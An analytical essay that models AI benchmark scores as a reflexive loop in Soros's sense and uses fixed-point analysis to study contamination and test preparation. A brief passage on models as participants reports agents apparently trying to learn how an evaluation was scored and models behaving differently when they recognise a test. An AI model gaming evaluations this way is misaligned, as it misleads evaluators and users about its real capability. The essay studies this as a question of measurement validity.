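# Published AI benchmarks as a reflexive loop: what fixed-point analysis predicts about where scores settle

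## Published AI benchmarks and Soros's theory of reflexivity

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, one of the most influential between 2022 and 2024, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Rival developers read them, decide what to change in their own training, and publish new scores, which the first developer reads in turn.

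The investor George Soros developed a theory of what he called reflexive situations, in which people's views of a situation change it. Other authors later wrote this feedback loop as a mathematical rule that turns the state in one round into the state in the next, and looked for fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged. Benchmarks seem well suited to the same analysis because their scores are numbers and arrive in rounds.

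### Who publishes scores, and who acts on them

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about a hundred critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics that represents some task or ability, and that a research community has typically chosen as its shared way of comparing models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components: the prediction problem, the data, the metric and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. On that definition, publication is part of what makes something a benchmark. Machine-learning researchers also put their test questions on the internet for anyone to download. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out how odd this is by the standards of statistics, where the prescribed practice is to keep test questions locked away.

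Developers are the most visible publishers of scores, but others publish them too. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, runs every widely available model through a common set of tests and publishes the results beside each model's price and speed. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, had scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Its operators ran all the tests with public code so that outsiders could repeat them.

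Buyers can use benchmark scores to choose between models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between companies' models by changing one string of text. A version that enters in the top tenth for capability loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it keeps about four percent of its launch-period share. Newer versions from rival firms take four fifths of the lost share. The paper estimates capability from benchmark scores and assumes that buyers choose on capability and price. Its results show how much revenue depends on staying ahead, at least among customers who can switch easily. They don't establish that buyers looked at any scores, since buyers who tried both models and kept the better one would produce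 the same data.

The evidence on investors is suggestive but not conclusive. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Banca d'Italia, compares two Chinese models whose scores were close to the best available when they were released. Around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0%. Around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, rival Chinese laboratories had the heaviest losses, with Zhipu AI falling 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Zhipu had until then owned the highest-scoring downloadable model on Artificial Analysis's index, and losing that position may have caused its shares to fall, but Taboga does not claim that it did. Both releases came during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United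 States and Iran. R1 alarmed investors mainly because it reportedly cost so little to train. Still, company heads evidently think that shareholders care about scores, since Hardt notes that they recite their MMLU results in shareholder presentations.

Eriksson and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and uses them to help check the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

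Developers consider benchmark scores when they train models because customers, investors and regulators watch those scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives examples from developers' own technical reports. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3, two families of downloadable models, chose their mixture of training data by comparing benchmark results for different mixtures. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like the question-answering that benchmarks ask for.

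### Seeing the exam paper and practising for the exam

One plainly illegitimate form of preparation is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where the benchmarks also appear. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) explains that a higher score may then come from a gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure or from memorisation of the test. It concludes that many prominent model releases underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because the usual methods for spotting overlap miss cases. In a position paper, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that most models come with no public figures for the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't work them out because they have no access to the training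 data.

Training on the test task means training on material of the same kind as the benchmark, but without its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors, who introduced the term, do not regard it as cheating. It is roughly like a pupil spending the whole term on past papers, rather than seeing the exam paper in advance. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, offers a thought experiment about GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by something closer to a practised routine.

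Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this sort of practice can move a score. They divided 56 language models by whether developers had trained them before or after November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention such practices. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

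The researchers also reversed the experiment by giving the practice material only to older models. This produced an advantage similar to the one newer models had had, and slightly larger. Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, where a model's answer is the option it rates the likeliest continuation of the question. A lead appeared when the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice. Much of the apparent progress between the older and newer models therefore came from preparation for the test. The models tested are now old and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to current systems.

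A benchmark score reflects both capability and benchmark-specific skill. Capability carries over to new tasks of the kind the benchmark is supposed to represent, while benchmark-specific skill comes from preparing for that benchmark and does not carry over. A memorised answer is clearly benchmark-specific. Practice at multiple choice is harder to classify, because it carries over to other multiple-choice tests but probably does little to help a customer who asks an open-ended question. Whether it counts as capability on MMLU depends on what people take MMLU to test.

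That dependence is why validity is a matter of the conclusion as well as the test. Validity, which the research literature usually calls "construct validity", is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion about capability that people draw from it. The same scores can support one conclusion but not another. In image recognition, Hardt reports, models tend to rank in the same order from one benchmark to another, but their percentages change. A reader could therefore safely conclude that model A was better than model B, but not that A would label 90% of new pictures correctly. With language models even the order is in doubt, he argues, since a worse model may score higher just because it was trained more heavily for the test.

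### Fallibility and the two functions

Soros set out his theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* in 1987, but few academics paid attention. In 2013 the *Journal of Economic Methodology* devoted a symposium to it. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Soros and academics debate reflexivity and economics*, the organisers invited a new article from Soros and responses from eighteen scholars. In that article, Soros traces the theory to his student days in London in the late 1950s. He was reading the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can know empirical truths with certainty, and could not reconcile this with the economics he was studying, which assumed perfect knowledge.

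Soros's theory has two principles, fallibility and reflexivity. Fallibility means that people who take part in a situation never see it quite as it is. They can know particular facts, but their overall view will be biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity means that people act on these imperfect views and so affect the situation. If investors believe that markets are efficient, Soros writes, they will invest differently, and this will change the markets, though not necessarily by making them more efficient. Similarly, developers who believe a benchmark is a good measure of mathematical ability will train towards it, which may make it a worse measure.

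Soros then distinguishes two functions of people's thinking. Through the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and causation runs from the world to the mind. Through the manipulative function, they try to change the world to their advantage, and causation runs from the mind to the world. In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, a lecture to economists, Soros (1994) called the second the participating function, but he came to prefer "manipulative" because it stresses intention. The term doesn't imply trickery, so a developer who honestly improves a model after a disappointing score is exercising the manipulative function as much as one who games the test.

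The cognitive function takes the state of the world as its input and produces a view. The manipulative function takes a view and produces a new state of the world. Either would be simple if it operated alone, because its input would be an independent variable, a quantity that can be known first. When both operate at once, the input of each is the output of the other. Developers' beliefs about the competition depend on the published scores, and those scores depend on what developers believed when they trained their models. Neither function has an input from outside the loop, which is what Soros means when he writes that each deprives the other of its independent variable.

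Soros uses two sentences to show how reflexivity affects truth. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anybody thinks, so a person can check it against the facts. "I love you" affects the person who hears it, whose response may change the speaker's feelings and therefore whether the sentence is still true. Benchmarks give rise to both kinds of statement. "This model answered 80% of the questions correctly" is like the sentence about rain, because the model is finished and no opinion will change the count. "A model that scores 80% on this test is good at mathematics" is more like "I love you". Once enough customers believe it, developers have a reason to raise the score by whatever means is easiest, and a statement that was true when first made can become false.

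### Feedback, and why Soros distrusts equilibrium

Soros calls feedback negative when it brings people's views closer to the facts, and positive when it drives them further away. Negative feedback is self-correcting. It can continue indefinitely, and if little changes outside the loop, views and facts may end up in agreement. Positive feedback reinforces itself until views are so far from the facts that people notice, and then the movement reverses. Soros's account of financial booms and busts starts from this pattern.

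In one of Soros's examples, banks in the 1970s judged whether a country could repay its loans by looking at ratios such as its debt to its national income. The banks mistakenly treated these ratios as objective facts, independent of their own actions. Lending improved the ratios, and better ratios encouraged more lending, until the United States raised interest rates in 1980 and the loans went bad in 1982.

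Applying these definitions to benchmarks requires specifying which views and which facts they refer to. Developers can easily keep their beliefs about published scores accurate, but accuracy is harder for beliefs about capability. In principle, a loop could bring everyone to perfect agreement about the scores while their beliefs about what the models can do drifted further from the truth.

Soros does not think that loops usually end in agreement of any kind. In the 2013 essay he calls equilibrium a limiting case, an extreme form of negative feedback that is unlikely to occur in reality, and he prefers to speak of "near-equilibrium conditions". In *The Soros Lectures* (2010), he says more bluntly that the concept of equilibrium is "in direct contradiction" with reflexivity. So the search for resting points in his theory comes from other people and goes partly against his intention.

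Others who have worked on reflexivity include an engineer and several economists. *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity* (Kwong, 2009) studies what happens when one repeatedly applies a pair of equations that Soros printed in 1987 but did not develop. Birshtein and Borsevici had begun this work in 2002 and found that the equations have equilibria. Soros still wrote in 2013 that reflexive loops lacked a rigorous analysis. In the symposium, Guala's *Reflexivity and equilibria* (2013) replied that standard economic theory can handle reflexivity by using models with several equilibria. Guala sees the difficulty as one of information, since participants and theorists cannot always tell where the equilibria and tipping points are. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (2013), from the same symposium, relates Soros's principle to states in which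 people's expectations very nearly bring about the outcome they expect.

Soros has a serious reason to distrust calculated equilibria, which is that people can change how they respond and nobody can put probabilities on how they will. An equilibrium calculated from developers' habits this year is of little use if the habits are different next year. But in the 1994 lecture he concedes that reflexivity occurs only intermittently, and that views and facts tend to converge in normal conditions. A calculated equilibrium can also serve as a conditional statement, rather than a forecast, about where things would end up if developers went on responding as they do now. Such a statement can be useful even if developers later change how they respond. Guala's point seems more troublesome for benchmarks, because one can't calculate an equilibrium without knowing how developers respond, and Kwong leaves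 open how anybody would find that out.

### What a fixed point is

The mathematical name for such a resting place is a fixed point, a state that the loop reproduces unchanged on the next round. For example, a village hall might serve supper every Friday. Twenty people come each week because they like the food, and others come because they have heard that the supper is popular. The second group is always half the size of the previous week's total attendance. If 104 people come on the opening night, the second supper draws 20 + 52 = 72, and the next ones draw 56, 48, 44, 42 and 41. If a snowstorm keeps all but 8 people at home one Friday, attendance recovers to 24, then 32, 36, 38 and 39.

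Both sequences are approaching 40. If 40 people come one week, 20 people come the next week for the food and 20 for the reputation, so attendance stays at 40. Solving *x* = 20 + *x*/2, where *x* is attendance, gives this number directly, and 40 is the only solution. The example is reflexive in a small way, because the people who come for the reputation base their view on last week's attendance and add to this week's.

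Forty is also a stable fixed point, meaning that the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Kwong compares this to a ball near the bottom of a bowl. Other fixed points are unstable, like a ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl. If every guest came back the following week with one friend, and 40 people dropped out each time, attendance would still stay at 40 once it was there, because 80 − 40 = 40. But 41 guests would become 42, then 44, then 48, and attendance would keep moving away from 40.

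Attendance can settle without being a good guide to the cooking. Under the original rule, attendance for a better cook who attracted 30 regulars would settle at 60. In both cases, attendance is double the number who come for the food, so it overstates the cook's appeal but still ranks the two cooks correctly. If the organisers disliked empty chairs and gave away meals until they had filled all 80 seats, attendance would settle at 80 at once, whoever was cooking.

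The same two questions apply to a benchmark. The first is whether the published scores settle, and if so, where. The second is whether the settled scores still measure capability, and answering the first does not answer it. If every new model scores 95%, that could be because every developer has learned to build a capable model or because every developer has learned to do well on that particular test, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

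## Writing the benchmark loop as two functions

To work out where benchmark scores settle, one first needs a rule that turns one round of scores into the next. Soros printed the outline of such a rule in *The Alchemy of Finance*, as two equations:

*y* = *f*(*x*)

*x* = φ(*y*)

Here *x* is the situation, *y* is the participants' view of it, *f* is the cognitive function and φ is the manipulative function.

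### Putting the equations in order of time

Taken together, the equations identify only the situations and views that already fit each other. They don't show what happens when people start from a view that doesn't fit, so Kwong added time. In round *i*, participants form a view of the current situation, *y*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ). Acting on that view produces the next round's situation, *x*ᵢ₊₁ = φ(*y*ᵢ). Starting from any *x*₀, an analyst can calculate *y*₀, then *x*₁, then *y*₁, and continue for as long as the functions stay the same. This free choice of starting point suits the subject. Soros (2014) remarks in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* that a circle has no beginning, so he has to enter his own wherever he can.

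Kwong's example is a currency, with *x* as the exchange rate and *y* as the domestic interest rate. One party uses the exchange rate to form an opinion about the interest rate. Another reacts to that interest rate, which produces a new exchange rate. Kwong assumes that both functions exist. The example blurs facts and views a little, because an interest rate is a public fact as well as somebody's opinion. For a benchmark, *y* has to be something people believe. If it were just another published number, the loop would contain no views, and there would be no reason to call it reflexive.

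We can also merge the two functions into one, *x*ᵢ₊₁ = φ(*f*(*x*ᵢ)), as in the village supper example, where the rule went straight from one week's attendance to the next. Kwong warns that the merged rule hides how the two functions jointly determine what happens. Keeping them separate is also practical for benchmarks, because different policies change different functions. Publishing less detail changes *f* by changing what developers can learn, while a rule against training on test questions changes φ by changing what they do with the same knowledge.

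### Who sees what, and who can change what

Besides developers, the computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes evaluators, buyers, funders, regulators and the media. Some information in it is public, some is private to one participant, and some, including the models' true capabilities, is hidden from everyone. The following table adapts the paper's account to a single benchmark and leaves out the media, who mainly pass on what others have published.

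| Participants | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Published scores, their own internal tests, data from users | How they train, what they release, which scores they publish |
| Evaluators | Models' answers and scores | The questions, the scoring rule, what they publish, when they retire the test |
| Buyers | Published scores, news coverage, their own experience | Which model they pay for |
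| Funders | Scores, sales, news, reports of incidents | Which developers get money |
| Regulators | Leaderboards, technical reports, audits, reports of incidents | Rules on testing and disclosure |

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds the people who write and label the test questions. They have no stake in who wins, but they affect the loop because each wrong answer in the key lowers the ceiling, the highest score a model can honestly reach.

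Developers see far more scores than they publish. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model, because the tests are fairly cheap and quick. A developer might therefore test and adjust a model many times before publishing a score. An analysis that counts each released model as one round includes only the final result of this private loop.

The published score, *s*, is a better choice for *x* than capability, because everyone sees the same number and it arrives once per release. People care about capability, but nobody in the table sees it directly, so it cannot be the input of the cognitive function. Buyers come closest, through their experience of using a model, but they see only how it does on their own work.

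A round is then one generation of models. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, each round lasts a month and follows a fixed order. Developers update their models, the evaluator publishes scores, and developers revise their beliefs about what the benchmarks reward. Buyers, regulators and funders respond afterwards, and any new money reaches developers at the start of the next round. Buyers and funders therefore affect the next score only through developers. A simpler analysis can drop them as separate participants and count their influence as part of how strongly developers respond to a disappointing score.

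Evaluators are harder to absorb in this way. If they change the questions, *s* no longer has the same meaning as in the last round. Developers may also influence the change. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a firm that puts effort into shifting a benchmark's weights towards what it already does well, and finds that the incentive to do so grows with the stakes attached to the scores. For now, it is simplest to hold the benchmark fixed and consider only how developers respond.

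### What publication can and cannot change

A developer can freeze a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a question. Publishing the model's score then does not change them. Soros similarly points out that the discovery of the uncertainty principle did not change the behaviour of a single particle.

A benchmark score changes later models but not the one that was tested, so the loop runs from one generation to the next and would end if developers stopped building new models. In Soros's example of the banks and their debt ratios, by contrast, lending changed the finances of the same country that the ratios described.

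The claim "Model A is good at mathematics", if true, stays true until someone retrains model A. The general claim that a high score shows mathematical ability can become false because it also covers future models. Suppose the first five models to reach 80% got there through better reasoning. Their success makes 80% a target, and the next five reach it by practising thousands of similar problems. The general claim no longer holds for these newer models, although neither the test nor the older models have changed. A buyer who learned to trust the benchmark from the early results would now be wrong to trust it.

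### Whether the tested models are participants

The analysis so far treats models as passive objects that people build and measure. Soros restricts reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants", and he wonders, without settling the matter, whether a chimpanzee, a dolphin or a computerised stock-trading program might qualify. He lists language first among the characteristics unique to humans, but it separates humans from machines less clearly now than it did in 2013.

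Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, defines a participant without using the word "thinking". A participant needs a goal, a way to perceive its surroundings, a way to act on them, and an internal model that connects perception to action and can change with experience. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this definition, and Beinhocker thinks hedge funds' trading robots have arguably created an artificial reflexive market.

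AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can meet it too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents involved in a security incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored. An agent that forms a view about the scoring and acts on it performs both of Soros's functions, whether or not it experiences anything.

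In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that a model adapts to an evaluation directly, because it can learn to suit the test without a human having to understand the test first. This is a fair description of training in which a benchmark, or something like it, supplies the reward. It is too sweeping for an ordinary benchmark run, in which the model answers the questions and its weights stay the same. A model with frozen weights may still behave differently if it recognises a test, but it cannot carry a lesson from one run to the next unless somebody stores the lesson or trains the model on it.

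There are thus two loops. Developers respond to published scores over months, while an agent may respond to a test while taking it. Only the slower loop is visible in published scores, so the simple model below includes only developers. Points a model gains by exploiting the scoring do not carry over to fresh tasks, so they count as benchmark-specific skill even if they don't come from preparation.

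### A loop with numbers in it

The numbers in this example are invented. Scores run from 0 to 1. The ceiling, *L*, is 0.95, because one in twenty answers in the key is wrong. The first model scores 0.40.

Developers look at the published score and see how much is left to gain:

*y* = *f*(*s*) = *L* − *s*

This is a view because it compares the score with a goal, rather than just restating the score. Beinhocker includes this comparison in his account of the cognitive function, which has to find the gap between the perceived state and the desired one. On where developers get the goal, *Reality Check* (2025) observes that benchmarking defines what counts as success in the field, and that the tests can influence research priorities and investment.

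Each new generation then closes a share *k* of the gap. The part that remains is (1 − *k*)*y*, and the new score is the ceiling minus what remains:

φ(*y*) = *L* − (1 − *k*)*y*

If *k* were 0, the next model would only match the old score, and if *k* were 1, it would reach the ceiling at once. With *k* = 0.5, the first gap is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The next model closes half of it and scores 0.95 − 0.275 = 0.675. Developers then see a gap of 0.275 and close half of that with the following model, which scores 0.8125. The next two scores are 0.881 and 0.916.

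The gains shrink from 0.275 in the first round to 0.034 in the fourth, roughly as one would expect if models solve the easiest questions first. Closing a constant share of the gap is only the simplest of many rules that produce shrinking gains. There is some evidence that developers do work on gaps. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied data from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors. Because this is a gap to rivals and *L* − *s* is a gap to the ceiling, the finding supports the general shape of φ more than this particular formula.

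### Splitting the score

To show whether the models are learning mathematics or learning the test, the score has to have two parts:

*s* = *c* + *b*

Here *c* is capability and *b* is benchmark-specific skill. Suppose the first model has no benchmark-specific skill, so all of its 0.40 is capability. From then on, a share *p* of every gain is benchmark-specific and the rest is capability. With *p* = 0.6, the first gain of 0.275 adds 0.165 to *b* and 0.11 to *c*. The same calculation for later gains gives the following figures, some of them rounded.

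| Generation | Published score *s* | Gap to the ceiling *y* | Capability *c* | Benchmark-specific skill *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.275 | 0.510 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 0.1375 | 0.565 | 0.2475 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.069 | 0.5925 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.916 | 0.034 | 0.606 | 0.309 |

After four generations, the published score has more than doubled while capability has risen by about half. A buyer who relied on the published score would expect the fourth-generation model to get about 92% of fresh problems right, but it would get about 61%.

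The value of *p* has no effect on the published scores, because developers in this model respond only to *s*. Capability in the fourth generation would be 0.916 if *p* were 0 and still 0.40 if *p* were 1, but the second column of the table would be the same. So nobody could work out *p* from the published scores alone, however many rounds they collected. They would need other evidence, such as results on fresh tasks.

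*The Benchmark Ceiling* similarly distinguishes a firm's investment in genuine quality from its investment in optimising for the benchmark, but those are amounts of effort, while *c* and *b* are results. A developer might put a tenth of its budget into practice questions and get most of its new points from them, so *p* = 0.6 doesn't mean that developers spend 60% of their money on test preparation. It also doesn't mean that they intend to mislead anyone.

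Buyers can also be disappointed because they don't need the kind of task a benchmark represents, however its score divides into *c* and *b*. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, published scores drift away from what buyers get even though every skill in it is genuine. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than buyers' needs justify, and developers learn from their results that investing in what the benchmarks reward raises scores faster. A coding benchmark might measure coding perfectly and still be a poor guide for someone who wants clear letters to customers.

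### Where the illustration is crude

Small models of this kind can do harm if people take them literally. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that an abstract game about evaluations is likely to leave out something important, and that practitioners may not notice the difference between the game and reality. It recommends using such models to examine particular arguments about what an evaluation shows. The table above is a counterexample to one such argument, that scores near the ceiling must mean capability near the ceiling. A counterexample doesn't need realistic numbers, though a forecast would.

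The most serious simplification is that *k* never changes. Beinhocker distinguishes reflexive systems, which require participants who revise their own rules, from ordinary feedback systems such as a room thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off by a fixed rule. The developers in the illustration behave like thermostats, because they never learn a better way to train or decide that the benchmark is no longer worth the effort. The illustration is therefore not reflexive by Beinhocker's standard, and it shows only what one fixed way of responding leads to.

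The developers in this model also have a fixed goal and perfect knowledge of it. In practice, nobody knows exactly how many answer keys are wrong, so developers have to guess where the ceiling is. Their motives may also change. Davis (2013) points out in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* that people learn about their own motivations by acting on them, and that this feedback gets less attention than the effect of action on knowledge. A company that reached the top of a leaderboard and gained no customers from it might care much less about the next 3 points.

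A single score for a single developer also leaves out differences between capabilities and competition between developers. Raman and colleagues give each developer several capabilities to invest in, such as mathematics and coding, with diminishing returns to investment, and each developer cares about its results relative to the others'. Developers in their model can reach similar overall levels while keeping different strengths, which one number per model could not show. The loop here also omits measurement error. Dave and colleagues draw a slightly random score in each round and publish the highest so far, to imitate how developers report results. That rule would make no difference here, because every new score is higher than the last, but with random errors it would favour lucky results.

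Adding *c* and *b* treats them as separate sources of points, but practice with a test's format may help a model show an ability it already had. There is also no good reason for *p* to stay the same. It might rise if real improvements became harder to find while practice questions remained easy to produce. If *p* were 0.6 for the first gain and 0.9 for the next three, capability in the fourth generation would be 0.534 instead of 0.606, and the published score would still be 0.916.

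## Finding the fixed points and testing whether they are stable

The two functions in the numerical illustration combine into a single rule for the next score:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *L* − (1 − *k*)(*L* − *s*ᵢ)

At a fixed point the two scores are equal. Setting both to *s̄* and rearranging gives *k*(*L* − *s̄*) = 0. As long as developers close some share of the gap, the only fixed point is the ceiling, *L* = 0.95.

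This was easy because the illustration came with a formula. Nobody has a formula for how real developers respond, so it helps to know what we can conclude from less information.

### Why a continuous response must have a fixed point

Economists asked a version of this question long before Soros. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change people's behavior and so prove wrong. A forecaster could adjust the forecast for this reaction, but people would react to the adjusted forecast too. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani trace the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences to this infinite regress. They had already published an answer in 1954, and Herbert Simon gave much the same answer for election forecasts that year. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt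 and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of work on predictions that influence their own targets, restates the argument in modern terms.

In an invented election, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters side with whoever seems to be losing, so each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point. A private forecast of 60% is correct. If the forecaster publishes it, the candidate gets 57.5%. If the forecaster publishes 57.5% instead, the candidate gets 58.1%. A published forecast of 58% is correct because it lowers the candidate's share by 2 points, from 60% to 58%.

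Simon's argument shows that such a number always exists if the response is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the result jump. The response can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the published prediction along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Prediction and result are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because the result can't be below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because the result can't be above 100%. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the prediction at that point comes true when published.

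In one dimension this is the intermediate value theorem of elementary calculus. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to several quantities at once.

The same drawing works for a benchmark, even though a published score is not a forecast of the next one. This round's published score goes along the bottom and the next round's score goes up the side. Both lie between 0 and 1, so they stay inside the square. If the next score depends continuously on the current one, at least one score would therefore be followed by the same score, whatever the developers' motives. Such a score need not be a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing only its own choices.

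The argument does not locate the fixed point or show that anyone would reach it. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (Polakow, Gebbie and Flint, 2026) stresses that the 1954 papers showed only that correct public prediction was possible. Suppose sympathy for the underdog were six times as strong, so that, for forecasts between 30% and 70%, each point above 50% lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points and each point below raised it by 1.5. A forecast of 54% would still come true. But a forecaster who started with 60%, and corrected each forecast to the result it would have produced, would go to 45%, then 67.5%, then 33.75%, moving further from 54% each time.

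### Responses that jump

Critics have attacked the assumption of continuity. John Barrow, who wrote a book on impossibility, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". In *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, Polakow and his co-authors cite Henshel (1995) for a related complaint that smooth reaction functions conflict with what we know of social behaviour, so the theorem rarely applies.

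Jumps do occur in practice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. Near that threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help, and so change the outcome a great deal. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) constructs an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No prediction comes true, and a forecaster who keeps learning from the last result alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

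The gaps between possible benchmark scores are so small that they hardly matter. On MMLU, for example, they are only 0.007 percentage points. Developers' all-or-nothing choices are a bigger problem. Suppose a developer assigns a team to a benchmark if its last model scored below 0.80, and the next model then scores 0.88. If the last model scored 0.80 or higher, the developer moves the team to other work, and the next model scores 0.74. The scores alternate between 0.88 and 0.74 and never settle. In Simon's square, the response line drops at 0.80 from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so there is no fixed point.

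Only a downward jump in the line can remove the fixed point. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot take it from above to below. A benchmark could therefore lack a fixed point only if a slightly higher published score led to a suddenly lower one next time. That could happen with a single company that loses interest, as in the example. It is less likely for an average over many companies, because they would lose interest at different scores and their separate drops would average out to a gradual decline.

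A correct prediction may also fail to exist even without an obvious threshold. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Jordan found that even when the economy was otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless the forecaster based it on a very narrow class of data.

### Deriving the test for stability

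The election in which voters strongly sympathize with the underdog has a fixed point that the forecaster's corrections never reach. Kwong's main theorem uses the slopes of the two functions to distinguish such points from stable ones.

Let (*x̄*, *ȳ*) be a fixed point, so that *f*(*x̄*) = *ȳ* and φ(*ȳ*) = *x̄*, and suppose that something moves the situation a small distance *e* away, to *x̄* + *e*. The slope of *f* at *x̄*, written *f*′(*x̄*), is the amount by which the view changes for each unit of change in the situation. The new view is therefore about *ȳ* + *f*′(*x̄*)*e*. Acting on that view changes the next situation by the slope of φ times the error in the view:

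*x*ᵢ₊₁ ≈ *x̄* + φ′(*ȳ*)*f*′(*x̄*)*e*

One round has multiplied the original error by φ′(*ȳ*)*f*′(*x̄*), and each later round multiplies it by the same number again. The error dies away if

|φ′(*ȳ*)*f*′(*x̄*)| < 1

and grows if the product is larger than 1 in size. If the product is exactly 1 or −1, the test gives no answer. A strong reaction can therefore be harmless if views respond weakly to the facts, since only the product matters. A positive product means that the loop approaches the fixed point from one side, and a negative product means that it overshoots and alternates. In the two elections, where the forecaster's corrections amount to copying the last result, the products are −0.25 and −1.5.

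In the illustration, a score that is higher by one point makes the perceived gap smaller by one point, so the slope of *f* is −1. The slope of φ is −(1 − *k*). Their product is 1 − *k*, which lies between 0 and 1 for any realistic *k*, so the ceiling is a stable fixed point. Because both functions are straight lines, the calculation is exact at any distance and not just for small errors:

*L* − *s*ₙ = (1 − *k*)ⁿ(*L* − *s*₀)

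With *k* = 0.5, the score comes within one percentage point of the ceiling after six generations, while with *k* = 0.2 it takes eighteen. The value of *k* affects how long the loop takes to settle but not where it settles.

If *k* is 0, every score is a fixed point. Kwong describes the general form of this case, in which φ is the inverse of *f* (it exactly undoes what *f* does) and the two parties to the loop agree on every pair of situation and view. He suggests that a loop close to this case will move "rapidly" to a stable fixed point. But in the illustration, when *k* is close to 0, the score moves slowly towards the ceiling, because φ is close to the inverse of *f* and the product of the slopes is therefore close to 1.

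### Changing habits and record scores

Soros objected to equilibrium because people change how they respond, which the illustration can represent by letting *k* vary. If *k* varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the gap still shrinks by at least a fifth in every round, and the score still approaches 0.95. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a similar result for a broader family of loops. If the multiplier changes from round to round but stays below some fixed number less than 1, the influence of the starting point shrinks toward zero, although the loop may not settle at a single point if its surroundings keep changing.

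The result is different if developers gradually lose interest. Suppose *k* is 0.5 for the first new model and halves with each model after that. The gap never shrinks below about 29% of its original size, and the score settles at about 0.79, although the test allows higher scores. As *k* approaches 0, every score comes closer to being a fixed point, so the score stays where it was when the effort ran out. An outsider who saw only that scores had leveled off at 0.79 could not tell whether they had reached a ceiling or developers had moved on to something else.

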